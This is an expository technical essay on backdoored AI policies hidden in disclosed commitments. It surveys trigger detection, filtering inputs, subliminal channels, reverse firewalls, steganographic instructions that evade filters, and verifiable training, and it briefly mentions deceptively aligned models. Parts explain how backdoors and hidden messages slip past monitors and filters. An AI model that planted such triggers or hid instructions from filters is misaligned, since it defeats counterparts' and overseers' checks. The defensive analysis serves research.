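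Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this one, it examines how the function reaches its answer. They warn that simple mechanistic defences can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simpler formula on only one input. When the inputs are random, each gate in Read's formula still receives every possible pattern of values at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that looks for unusual patterns at individual gates would therefore miss that one input, although rewriting the formula exposes it.

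If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient method can recognise the trigger for all polynomial-size circuits. In the proof, the original function uses a secret key to produce answers that look random to anyone without the key, and the attacker obfuscates this function. After the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random, the attacker "punctures" the key, producing a weaker key that works everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the answer there. The attacker then builds a circuit from the punctured key, writes in the wrong answer for $x^*$, and obfuscates the result.

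The argument uses a third circuit, which has the punctured key and the right answer written in. This circuit computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the written-in answer, and a defender with the punctured key can't tell which answer is right. So even a defender who has the trigger and the complete circuit can do no better than guess whether the circuit is backdoored.

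Kaneko points out that this barrier doesn't arise for backdoors installed only through training labels, but a committer can write its own weights. However, the proof relies on a function whose correct answers look random, unlike a promise to deliver once payment has arrived. The barrier is therefore a problem for policies whose correct action the counterpart can't work out independently. A defender with the original key could easily identify the trigger, so records of how the committer made the policy might help.

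### When the committer chooses the trigger

The theorem's error rates are averages over random inputs, but a committer with an escape clause chooses when to use it, so the triggers are not random. Suppose a million deals are equally likely and the majority vote is wrong on 5,000 of them. A trigger drawn at random would be one of those 5,000 once in 200 draws on average, but a committer that can identify them would choose one every time.

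The method that draws a nearby function offers some protection even here. Let $Q_g$ be the distribution from which the defender draws $h$ when it receives a function $g$. Each function's weight in $Q_g$ shrinks exponentially, at a rate $m$, with how often it disagrees with $g$. Christiano and colleagues prove that for every input $x$, whoever chose it,

$$\Pr_{h\sim Q_{f^*}}[h(x)\ne f(x)]\le e^{2m\varepsilon}\,\Pr_{h\sim Q_f}[h(x)\ne f(x)].$$

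With $m=1/\varepsilon$, the factor is about 7.4. If 1% of the functions drawn around the honest policy disagree with that policy about a deal, at most 7.4% of those drawn around the backdoored policy disagree with the honest policy about it. A clause that breaks this deal would nearly always raise an alarm, so the committer would do better to target a borderline deal, on which similar honest policies differ. A signature trigger attached to a routine deal also looks vulnerable to the voting method, since the samples would contain no valid signatures.

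The cleaning methods of Goldwasser and colleagues already cover triggers that the attacker chooses, but they assume that the attacker can't choose the distribution of inputs or the correct answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies another possibility, a classifier that learns from examples the attacker didn't label and may decline to answer. If the class of functions being learned has bounded VC dimension, the classifier makes few errors and rejects few ordinary inputs, even when an attacker with unlimited computing power chooses the test inputs. But it needs to see the test inputs as a batch before it answers.

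Deals often arrive one at a time. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) covers this case and proves a bound of order $d^2T^{3/4}$ on errors and abstentions over $T$ inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d=10$ and constants also ignored, the bound falls below $T$ only after 100 million inputs, so it is no use for a single decisive deal. The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't react to earlier answers. It is still an open question whether a similar result holds for every class of finite VC dimension against an attacker that does react.

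An attacker can sometimes defeat even an honestly trained policy. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes a task in which each input contains a plaintext bit and an encrypted bit. The encrypted bit is the correct answer, but the two bits match in ordinary inputs, so a policy learns to read the plaintext one. An attacker can send a pair that doesn't match, and nobody without the decryption key can tell. So if a deal depends on a record that only the committer can decrypt, the counterpart can't rely on an alarm to detect a mismatch.

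A similar problem arises with deceptive alignment, which motivated ARC's work. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. Its triggers would depend on its own reasoning instead of chance, and ARC doubts that the voting method would still work. ARC suggests studying other limits on the attacker, such as a smaller computing budget or a requirement to show the defender its computations.

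### When events choose the situation

Sometimes events outside the committer's control determine the decisive situation, as when a storm affects which claims an insurer receives. If the insurer published its policy before the storm and can't alter the claims, the counterpart doesn't need a detector. If the policy is wrong on at most one claim in a million, the chance that it mishandles even one of 1,000 random claims is at most 0.1%.

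The game is more relevant if the insurer publishes its policy after the storm. The insurer could then act in the same order as in the game, by taking an honest policy it had already trained, changing the answer to one large claim, and publishing the result. If the insurer had also published the earlier version, the claimant could run both on the claim and compare them.

Even a truly random situation may offer little protection if the important cases are rare. The fraction $\varepsilon$ weights situations by how often they occur, regardless of the stakes. If ruinous storms account for one claim in a million, a policy could reject all of those claims and stay within that limit. The counterpart should estimate the error rate separately for severe storms, for instance by simulating them.

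The random-trigger assumption also fails if the storm determines the claim but the insurer fills in part of the form, because the insurer can put a trigger in its part unless someone blocks it.

### An alarm at the decisive moment

A counterpart that sees the full description of a deal in advance can run the published policy on it and find out what the policy will do. If the counterpart also knows what the policy should do, it doesn't need a trigger detector. A detector helps when the right action is unclear, as it may be when a policy sets an insurance payout.

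The alarm helps the counterpart only if the counterpart can still act on it. In the running example, suppose the counterpart can cancel a deal after an alarm, leaving both sides with 0. With 1% false alarms and 2% missed triggers, a deal is worth 4.95 to it on average if the committer is honest, and −0.2 if the committer always uses its clause. The counterpart should then enter if at least 4% of committers are honest, compared with two thirds if it has no detector. If cancelling leaves it with −2 instead of 0, about 30% must be honest, and if cancelling leaves it with −10, the alarm is useless.

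A right to cancel can also deter the committer. Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate and $q$ the share of triggers that the detector misses. If the counterpart always cancels after an alarm, honouring the deal is at least as profitable for the committer as breaking it when

$$5(1-a)\ge12q.$$

With 1% false alarms, the detector can miss up to 41% of triggers and still deter the committer.

But the counterpart may not want to cancel, for the reason Bagwell gave. If the threat stops the committer from ever using its clause, every alarm is false. Even if the committer uses the clause in one deal in 10,000, an alarm raises the chance of a broken deal to only about 1%, well below the one-in-three risk the counterpart can accept. A counterpart deciding case by case would ignore the alarm, and a committer that expected this could use the clause more often. The parties can prevent this by agreeing in advance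 that an alarm cancels the deal automatically.

They could also agree to replace the policy's action with the majority vote, which predicts what the policy would have done without the clause. The committer would then have to run the voting models along with the policy. The replacement would save most deals that the clause would have broken, but a false alarm would hurt the counterpart more than cancelling would. If the vote is to break a deal that the policy would have honoured, the counterpart gets −10, instead of 5 from the honoured deal or 0 from a cancelled one. The committer would get 12, so it would have a reason to look for deals on which the vote makes this mistake.

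## Keeping activating inputs away from the policy

A backdoor key is useless if no trigger reaches the network. A counterpart that controls everything the policy sees can therefore be safe from an escape clause without finding it, removing it or recognising its triggers. This control is difficult because information can reach a policy in ways the parties may not have thought of.

### Routes to the network

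| Route | How a trigger could travel |
|---|---|
| The committer's own messages | The committer proposes a price whose last digits contain the trigger |
| An accomplice | A firm that the committer secretly controls places an order with those digits |
| The counterpart's data | The counterpart copies a reference number from one of the committer's old letters into its own form |
| Public events | The clause fires when a published share price ends in certain digits, and the committer waits for that day |
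| The clock | The clause fires after a certain date, and the committer delays the deal until then |
| The hardware | Whoever runs the machine affects the calculation through something other than the official input |

Activating inputs are easiest to guard against in the committer's messages, because the counterpart knows who wrote them. An order from an accomplice or a number in the counterpart's own records can also activate the backdoor, but it looks neutral. If the backdoor responds to public events or the time, the committer doesn't need to send a message and only has to choose when to make the deal.

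Hardware can affect which action a policy chooses even if the published weights run unchanged. Two processors can round the same calculation differently, which may change the choice when the policy is close to the boundary between two actions. The parties can largely remove this risk by having a neutral third party run the policy on a machine they have both specified.

The parties can also disconnect any input the policy doesn't need by setting all the first-layer weights on it to zero. Anyone with the weights can check this. *ServeGuard* certifies adapters that are similarly cut off from whatever a publicly declared monitor doesn't watch. In its tests, these adapters kept 98–99% of their usefulness, but triggers can still reach them through whatever the monitor watches.

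### Testing every possible input

Suppose a policy plays a five-round game and receives one of 64 possible messages (6 bits) in each round. There are $2^{30}$ possible histories, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that tests 10,000 a second would test them all in about 30 hours. With ten rounds there are $2^{60}$ histories, and the same computer would take about 3.7 million years.

If the counterpart tests the five-round policy on every possible history and it honours the deal in all of them, the policy has no trigger. A backdoor that responds to inputs would have to change the policy's action in at least one history, however the committer planted it and however well the weights hide it. The test also rules out natural adversarial examples.

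This doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability, which are asymptotic, because trying all $2^n$ inputs takes little compute only when $n$ is small. A signature that fits in 30 bits would be just as easy to forge by trying every possibility.

After the test, the parties could replace the network with a table that stores each decision, honour or break, as one bit. The table would take up about 136 megabytes and would remove any doubt about whether a processor's rounding could change a decision.

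The counterpart needs a rule that a program can apply to a billion answers, such as "deliver if payment has arrived". If the policy randomises, the counterpart should test the probability that the policy assigns to each action, since a single run might miss an unlikely one. Any random numbers that the committer supplies count as part of the input.

Enumeration can also work when only the committer's part of the input is small. Suppose a deal's description has thousands of entries, and the counterpart knows all of them except a 30-bit message from the committer. The counterpart can fix the known entries and run the policy on every possible message. If the policy honours the deal each time, no message can make it break this deal. The next deal needs a new test because the known entries will have changed.

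All this assumes that the policy starts each deal with an empty memory. If it remembers the previous five-round deal, the two deals form one history of ten rounds, and a complete test again takes millions of years. The parties can avoid this by resetting the policy between deals, although it then forgets anything useful it has learned.

An input the counterpart has overlooked also breaks the guarantee. A complete test of the five-round policy takes 30 hours without a clock, 30 days if the policy can read a clock that shows the hour of the day, and about 107,000 years if the clock shows the second of the year. A counterpart that doesn't know about the clock will stop after 30 hours, believing it has tested everything.

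### Menus, standard wording and randomness

Most policies receive far too much information for such a test. The counterpart, or a neutral party, can reduce the amount by rewriting each input before the policy receives it.

A fixed menu of messages is the strictest way to keep activating inputs away from the policy. A sender who chooses from $m$ options can convey at most $\log_2 m$ bits per choice. A price between zero and a million dollars, given to the cent, can carry about 27 bits. If the rewriter rounds it to the nearest thousand dollars, it can carry only about 10 bits. A 512-bit signature would then need 52 messages, so the parties must also limit how many messages the policy can store.

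Standard wording removes the sender's choice of phrasing. The rewriter turns a letter into a form such as "payment received: yes; delivery date: 12 March" and passes on only the form. The committer can still choose the facts it reports, but the counterpart can check many of them. If the committer can't lie about whether payment has arrived, it can't use that entry to send a signal.

When a detail has to remain but its exact form doesn't matter, the rewriter can choose the form at random. For example, a list of 20 items can be ordered in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways, enough to carry 61 bits. Shuffling the list or sorting it alphabetically destroys any message in the order. Both are more reliable than adding a little noise, which an error-correcting code may withstand, because they leave nothing of the original order to recover.

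The rewriter has to be independent of the committer. If the committer supplied the program that converts letters into forms, that program could insert the trigger. A general language model may also be a poor rewriter, because its paraphrases can depend on the wording of the original.

### Hidden messages in arms control

A protocol for verifying missile numbers led to the discovery of a similar problem. According to Simmons's *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes the plan. The Americans would keep moving 100 missiles, along with dummy loads, among the silos. A sealed unit in each silo would report whether a missile was there, and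 a Soviet-built cryptographic module would authenticate the report so that the Americans couldn't forge it.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that a report's signature could carry a hidden message. Many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same text. To send 10 hidden bits, a module can generate valid signatures until the last 10 bits of one match the message, which takes about 1,000 attempts. The signature passes every check, and 10 bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel. Simmons writes that the first ones could carry only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred.

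Some of the history is uncertain. According to ScienceBlogs, Simmons doesn't explain exactly how the original method worked, and one reader doubted his description of the treaty background. The US National Security Agency thought the weakness would be easy to prevent in practice. The Americans never used the system, because of its cost.

The episode suggests that if a counterpart wants signed inputs so it can tell who sent them, it should check the signatures outside the policy and pass on only the text. If each signature can hide 200 bits, three signed messages can carry a 512-bit trigger.

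### Reverse firewalls

Cryptographers later developed a general defence against channels of this kind. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, consider a user whose own computer may be working against her. A reverse firewall is a separate machine that sits between the computer and the outside world and may alter the messages passing in either direction. It has to meet three requirements:

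- If the computer works correctly, the firewall doesn't break the protocol.
- Whatever the computer does, the protocol remains as secure as it would be with a correct computer.
- Whatever the computer does, it can't leak information through the firewall.

A standard encryption scheme shows how a firewall can change a message without reading it. The sender encrypts $m$ as the pair $(g^r,\;m\,h^r)$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a number that the sender should choose at random. A corrupt sender might choose $r$ so that the pair contains a hidden signal. The firewall draws its own random number $s$ and multiplies the two parts by $g^s$ and $h^s$:

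$$(g^r,\;m\,h^r)\;\longrightarrow\;(g^{r+s},\;m\,h^{r+s}).$$

The recipient still decrypts $m$, but the sender's choice of $r$ no longer affects what the recipient sees.

The user doesn't have to trust the firewall with any secrets, because it has access only to messages and public information. The protocol must already be secure without the firewall if the user's computer is honest. A user can install several firewalls in a row, and one correct firewall is enough. For a disclosed policy, however, the counterpart's rewriter has to be the last one before the neural network, since a dishonest rewriter after it could add a trigger.

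Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen, in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, note that researchers usually assume a tampered device still performs its normal function. A backdoored policy also behaves normally until someone activates the backdoor. *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) later applied reverse firewalls to secure messaging.

Reverse firewalls rely on the precise meaning of cryptographic messages, which gives an exact rule for which changes leave $m$ intact. Nobody has such a rule for a sentence like "we'd prefer delivery before the holidays". A reverse firewall also leaves $m$ itself unchanged, so a trigger in the content of the message gets through. A menu protects a policy better than rewriting the form alone because it limits the content as well.

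### What the policy no longer sees

A policy that receives less information will make more mistakes. Suppose an insurer's policy receives only "roof damaged: yes" and pays a fixed sum. It can't tell a few missing tiles from a collapsed roof, so it overpays some customers and underpays others. A committer that helps write the menu could omit distinctions that would cost it money, but the counterpart can at least read the menu and object.

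In the running example, the counterpart's expected payoff from entering is $5-15q$, where $q$ is now the chance of a broken deal from any cause. A counterpart that sees a 20% chance of a clause firing expects a payoff of 2. If a menu makes the clause unusable but causes the policy to break 3% of deals by mistake, the expected payoff rises to 4.55. The menu is worth using as long as it prevents more broken deals than it causes. If the counterpart already trusts the committer and sees only a 1% chance of the clause firing, the same menu lowers the expected payoff from 4.85 to 4.55.

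### Filtering what a policy observes

A policy that drives a car or plays a video game can't take its inputs from a short list, because it has to react to sensors or a screen many times a second. For such policies, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an automatic filter that removes whatever doesn't look like part of a normal situation.

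The defender first runs the policy in a clean environment and records the states it observes, each of which is a list of numbers. The defender then finds the directions in which these states vary most. Together these directions span the "safe subspace", which Bharti and colleagues estimate from a small number of clean interactions. During use, the filter replaces each state $s$ with its projection onto the safe subspace:

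$$\hat s=\mu+P(s-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average clean state and $P$ keeps only the components along the safe directions. If someone adds a trigger $\Delta$ to the state, the filtered state changes by $P\Delta$. A trigger at right angles to the safe subspace has $P\Delta=0$, so it disappears.

The method comes with a guarantee for such triggers. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, state it as

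$$V^*-\hat V\le\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i}+\epsilon.$$

The left-hand side is how much less reward the filtered policy earns under attack than the best clean policy. $L$ limits how fast the policy's output can change with its input, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. $d$ is the number of safe directions, and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of clean states along the discarded directions. The last term, $\epsilon$, accounts for errors in estimating the subspace.

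The bound is weak at realistic settings. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of at most 1 per step, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, but the fraction in front of the square root is $10{,}000L$. In one test, Uddin and colleagues kept 80 of 160 directions and still discarded a variance of 0.69, which makes the first term about $8{,}300L$. The bound is then useful to the defender only if $L$ is below about 0.012, and a policy with so small an $L$ could hardly react to what it observes.

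#### Triggers that look normal

The assumption about where triggers lie is a more serious problem, because the committer chooses the trigger. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested the filter on the video game Breakout, in which a player knocks tiles out of a wall. The filter had removed the trigger used in earlier tests, a small white square in the corner of the screen. Vyas and colleagues instead used a missing tile, in a combination that looks like part of the game but can't arise under its rules. The filter did not remove this trigger, and the backdoor worked. Running the filter also took several days, longer than training the policy.

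They then monitored the network's internal activity instead. In a different game, a policy had to get across a grid with streams of lava, and the backdoor activated when the lava formed a cross. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of 64 neurons in 10,000 clean episodes. These classifiers caught up to 92% of the episodes with triggers, with 3% false alarms. But nobody had trained this backdoor to keep the network's activity looking normal, as a committer that knew about the classifiers might do.

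Uddin and colleagues measured how the filter's success depends on the trigger's position. Their policies control mobile phone networks and observe eight measurements over 20 time steps, so each input has 160 dimensions. The filter kept 20 directions in that space. When they confined the triggers to the discarded directions, the filter restored all the lost performance for four kinds of attack, which is close to what the algebra guarantees. They then ran the same attacks without confining the triggers and compared the filter with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal states from a compressed version.

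| Attack | Trigger's size outside the safe subspace, relative to its full size | Performance restored by the filter | Performance restored by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The autoencoder did much better, but these attackers hadn't designed their triggers to defeat it. A committer could look for a trigger that the autoencoder reproduces accurately. Another classifier separated normal from triggered states perfectly, but it was trained on labelled examples of both, and a counterpart normally has no examples of the trigger.

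The counterpart also has to collect the clean states itself. When a tenth of the sample used to estimate the safe subspace contained triggers, the filter's success against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the estimated subspace then included the trigger.

A projection reduces the number of directions but not the precision of the value along each one. If 20 values have 16 usable bits each, a filtered state can still hold 320 bits, and two such states can hold a 512-bit signature. If the committer controls the measurements, the filter would also have to round the values.

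Yu and colleagues look for unusual action probabilities rather than filtering inputs. When these persist for a set number of steps, their system starts replacing the policy's actions with ones typical of clean runs. The delay prevents unnecessary interventions, but the system would respond too late to stop a clause that needs only one action to break a deal.

### When no filter can tell the difference

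Better filters can't solve the problem in general. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that some language models accept harmful instructions that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent messages. The instructions are hidden in choices that an ordinary writer makes at random.

Suppose each sentence in a message has 16 equally natural wordings. An honest writer's choice of wording for each sentence amounts to 4 random bits. A dishonest writer encrypts an instruction into what looks like a string of random bits and uses those bits to choose the wordings, so the message looks exactly like an honest one. The model works out the bits from the wordings and decrypts the instruction. A 128-bit instruction takes 32 sentences. Real wordings aren't equally likely, so Ball and colleagues give a procedure that matches their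 actual frequencies and carries unused randomness over to later words.

They prove three versions of the result:

- If the sender and the model share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can recognise the instructions, assuming one-way functions exist. For a single instruction, a shared random key as long as the instruction is enough, without any cryptographic assumption.
- If the model has a public key, a sender can use it to encrypt instructions that only the model can read. The filter may know the public key too.
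- If neither has a key, the sender can lock the instruction in a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of time to solve. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it.

Solving the puzzle means computing $r^{2^t}\bmod n$, where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do $t$ squarings in a row, starting from $r$, and that extra computers don't help. The sender chose the primes and can use them to calculate the answer quickly.

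The version with a secret key suits an escape clause because the committer builds the policy and may need to send only one instruction. But in Ball and colleagues' model, the filter lacks full access to the network's weights, whereas the counterpart has all the weights of a disclosed policy. The policy must contain the key to decrypt instructions, and a counterpart that finds the key can decrypt them too. The committer would therefore have to hide the key in the weights, for instance by obfuscation.

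The puzzle version is easier to defeat if the counterpart has time to try each message on a copy of the published policy first. The counterpart can't do this if the policy has to act at once or if running it twice costs too much.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite messages, and connect them to watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text from a particular model. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a sender can construct instructions that survive a filter restricted to the same kind of editing. Light paraphrasing may therefore not be enough to remove such instructions.

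All the results about incoming messages assume that innocent messages vary a great deal. A choice from a menu of 64 options carries at most 6 bits, so the results don't apply to it. A counterpart can therefore protect a policy that chooses among a few standard contracts much more easily than one that negotiates in ordinary language. In ordinary language, any restriction strong enough to exclude hidden instructions would also remove much of what the parties want to say.

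### How small a leak can do harm

Reducing the room for hidden messages doesn't always reduce the damage proportionally. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) starts from a puzzle that computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which sends a bill to the program's owner. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. One solution is for the customer to write the bill and the owner to accept or reject it, so the program can't choose the amount. A fixed menu written by the counterpart works the same way.

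Where such a channel can't be closed, Lampson suggested making it as narrow as possible without losing the system's usefulness. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not help if the sender and receiver are strategic. They can use their shared knowledge to agree, without any communication, on which fact matters most. The channel then has to carry only the answer, and a single bit may be enough, for example to reveal whether someone is likely to default on a loan. He gives three conditions, any one of which would allow a limit on leakage to limit the harm as well:

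- The sender isn't strategic.
- The two parties lack the shared knowledge needed to pick out a harmful fact.
- The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

His argument concerns secrets leaving a system, but it also applies to instructions entering a policy. The committer designed the policy and can make it respond to any code they choose. An instruction to honour or break the commitment takes only one bit, so any channel that can carry one bit is enough.

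A one-bit trigger would be easy to find, however. If an ordinary yes/no entry determined whether the policy broke the deal, about half of a varied set of test deals would reveal it. To have a good chance of escaping a billion random tests, a trigger must occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion inputs, which takes about 30 bits or more. A narrow channel therefore helps the counterpart, provided they can test everything else that affects the policy.

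This protection fails if the policy has memory. An accomplice may have already sent the policy a signature, spread over months of routine business before the counterpart started filtering inputs. A single bit from a restricted menu can then be enough to make the policy break the deal. Tests on a fresh copy of the policy would not reveal this, because that copy never received the signature. The counterpart has to reset the memory before the deal or ensure that every input since the last reset was restricted.

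The counterpart might try to expose such an arrangement by posing as the committer and sending the policy secret orders. Schroeder de Witt points out that impersonation tests fail once agents can authenticate their messages, because the counterpart can't forge the committer's signature.

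## Joint and verifiable training

Input filters act on a policy that already exists. A counterpart that has a say in how the policy is trained can try to keep an escape clause out of the weights altogether. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this remedy in 2022. Their white-box backdoors tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so any check on training has to cover those numbers. They list three ways to do this:

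- The verifier supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them properly.
- A group of servers, not all of them dishonest, generates them by flipping coins together.

If the counterpart supplies the random weights, it could plant a backdoor and later make the committer's policy act against the committer. Supplying only a seed gives it much less freedom. A seed is a short string, perhaps 256 bits, from which a pseudorandom generator computes all the random numbers that training needs. Whoever chooses the seed can influence those numbers only by trying many seeds and keeping the one they like best.

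A committer cannot feasibly plant the Fourier-feature backdoor by trying different seeds. For a key chosen in advance, a fairly drawn vector's inner product with the key falls within 0.05 of a half-integer about one time in ten, so the chance that 1,000 vectors all do so is one in $10^{1000}$. The parties need to use a standard generator, however, because a committer that wrote its own could make every seed produce suitable vectors.

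A search over seeds can still find a lesser flaw, because policies trained from different seeds make different mistakes. Suppose one honest training run in 1,000 produces a policy that breaks a particular valuable deal. A committer that privately tries 1,000 seeds has a 63% chance of finding such a policy, and its final training run would be genuine. So neither party should choose the seed alone.

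### Flipping coins for a seed

The 2022 paper refers to a coin-flipping protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981, for people who don't trust each other and can't see each other's coins. Two parties can use the same idea to produce a 256-bit seed:

1. The committer draws two random strings, $a$ and $r$, and sends $c=H(a,r)$. $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, and $c$ is the fingerprint of the two strings.
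2. The counterpart draws a random string $b$ and sends it.
3. The committer reveals $a$ and $r$, and the counterpart checks that they produce $c$.
4. Both parties compute the seed $s=a\oplus b$, which has a 1 wherever $a$ and $b$ differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

The fingerprint hides $a$, so the counterpart can't choose $b$ based on $a$. The fingerprint also binds the committer, who can't feasibly find a different pair of strings with the same fingerprint after seeing $b$.

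One honest party is enough to make the seed random. If the counterpart picks each bit of $b$ by a fair coin toss, without knowing $a$, then each bit of $s$ is 0 half the time, whatever the committer picked. Similarly, if ten servers all send fingerprints before any reveals a string, the combined string is random even if nine collude, as long as the tenth picks its string randomly and independently.

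The committer can bias the result because it knows $s$ as soon as it receives $b$, before the counterpart does. If it dislikes the result, it can refuse to reveal $a$, blame a computer failure and ask to start again. With one free restart, a committer that wants a particular bit to be 1 would succeed 75% of the time instead of 50%. Larger groups have a similar problem. Suppose ten colluding servers wait until the others have revealed their strings, and the group leaves out any string that is missing. The ten can then pick from $2^{10}=1{,}024$ seeds by choosing which of their own strings to withhold.

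The simplest remedy is to allow one attempt and end the deal if the committer refuses to reveal its string. In the running example, a committer that walks away from a fair seed would then lose the 5 it would have earned from an honoured deal. A short deadline also helps, since the committer usually has to train a policy to find out what a seed will produce. If training takes a week and the committer has a minute to reveal its string, it can't tell in time whether the seed favours it. The parties can also swap roles, so that the counterpart sends the fingerprint and reveals its string last. The counterpart could then walk away after seeing the seed, but it was already free to decline the deal.

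Public randomness can replace the exchange of strings. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a seed that nobody can predict, so a trainer can't prepare a model beforehand and pass it off as the result of the required run. The parties might, for example, agree to use the hash of a future block on a public blockchain.

### Everything else that has to be fixed

A fair seed achieves little if the committer can adjust the rest of the training afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two ways to do this. A trainer that knows the current weights can construct examples that push them in a chosen direction, or reorder genuine examples to similar effect. The data therefore have to be final before anyone knows the seed, and the seed should determine their order.

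*zkUnlearner* (2025) calculates how much public randomness restricts a trainer who wants to pretend that different batches of data produced its updates. If the randomness determines the batches, and a dataset of a million examples is split into batches of 1,000, there are only 1,000 batches in each pass. The paper does not prove that the remaining chance of an approximate forgery is negligible.

Many training choices have to be settled in advance. Those in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) include the initial model, the data, the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the numerical precision and the stopping rule. The stopping rule matters because a trainer that can stop at any time can choose among many policies. In the main experiment by Choi and colleagues, training took 18,000 steps. A committer could examine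 the policy after every step and publish the version whose mistakes suited it best, although neighbouring versions would be very similar.

Even when everything on the list is fixed, two honest runs can differ. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and different GPU models split them differently. They can also generate different random numbers from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five GPU types agreed only when a program requested at most 40,960 random numbers at once. The remedy was to split larger requests. For example, a request for 100,000 numbers becomes two requests for 40,960 and one for 18,080.

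A verifier can also tolerate small differences in gradients. Su and colleagues measured how much the gradients from honest runs differed across ten types of GPU, and set the tolerance at three times those differences. Even without this threefold margin, their test rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps when the training settings stayed the same.

A tolerance gives the committer room to cheat, so it should not apply to the starting weights. In the earlier Fourier-feature example, the backdoor needed vectors in layers 0.05 apart. A committer could draw its vectors from the agreed seed and then move each one to the nearest layer, a distance of at most 0.025. This would plant the backdoor while changing each of the 100 affected weights in a vector by at most about 0.0025. The counterpart can prevent this by recomputing the starting weights from the seed and insisting on an exact match. If the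 committer has moved the vectors, the comparison also reveals the key, because every vector moved along the same line.

### Seeds made from the data

A counterpart that arrives after training is over can't take part in a coin flip. For this case, Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset:

$$s=H\bigl(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\mathrm{rand}}\bigr).$$

Here $d_1,\dots,d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins strings, and $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of any example produces an unrelated seed, so a trainer can't train on one dataset and afterwards find a more innocent one that leads to the same starting weights and order.

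This scheme makes it hard to lie about the data, but the committer can still try many seeds and choose the one it prefers. The number $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$ has about 4.3 billion possible values, and adding a blank space to one example gives the committer another 4.3 billion seeds. Suppose a feature of the starting weights that would help the committer occurs in one draw in a billion. If the committer can recognise the feature without training, trying every value of $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$ will find it with a probability of about 99%. If the feature shows up only in the finished policy, the committer must complete a training run for each seed, which limits how many it can try.

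A counterpart that is present from the start can prevent this. The committer first publishes a hash of the complete dataset. The parties then flip coins and combine the two results into the seed. The committer can still choose the dataset, but it can't know in advance which seed will go with it.

Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the policy's actions help determine its training data, so the data don't exist in advance. For a policy trained in a simulator, the parties would have to settle the simulator's code and random numbers in advance instead of the data.

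### Proving that the declared run took place

Once the parties have agreed on a training run, the counterpart needs evidence that the committer carried it out. It can be certain if it repeats the whole run on identical equipment, but this doubles the computation and requires access to all the data.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. To prove a training step, the trainer first publishes short fingerprints of the data and weights. It then writes the step as a system of equations over whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them, without revealing the training examples. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes this kind of proof for language models. If the trainer swaps an example, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting, at least one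 equation fails, and the verifier will reject the proof except with negligible probability.

Such proofs take a lot of time and memory to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews these requirements for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, a lightweight method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proofs for 10,000 steps would take between two and four weeks, while the training would take less than an hour. The proofs also need a lot of memory because they have to account for every intermediate number. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof of a single step involves about 2.9 terabytes in total, and it can run on one GPU only because the prover handles the layers one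 at a time.

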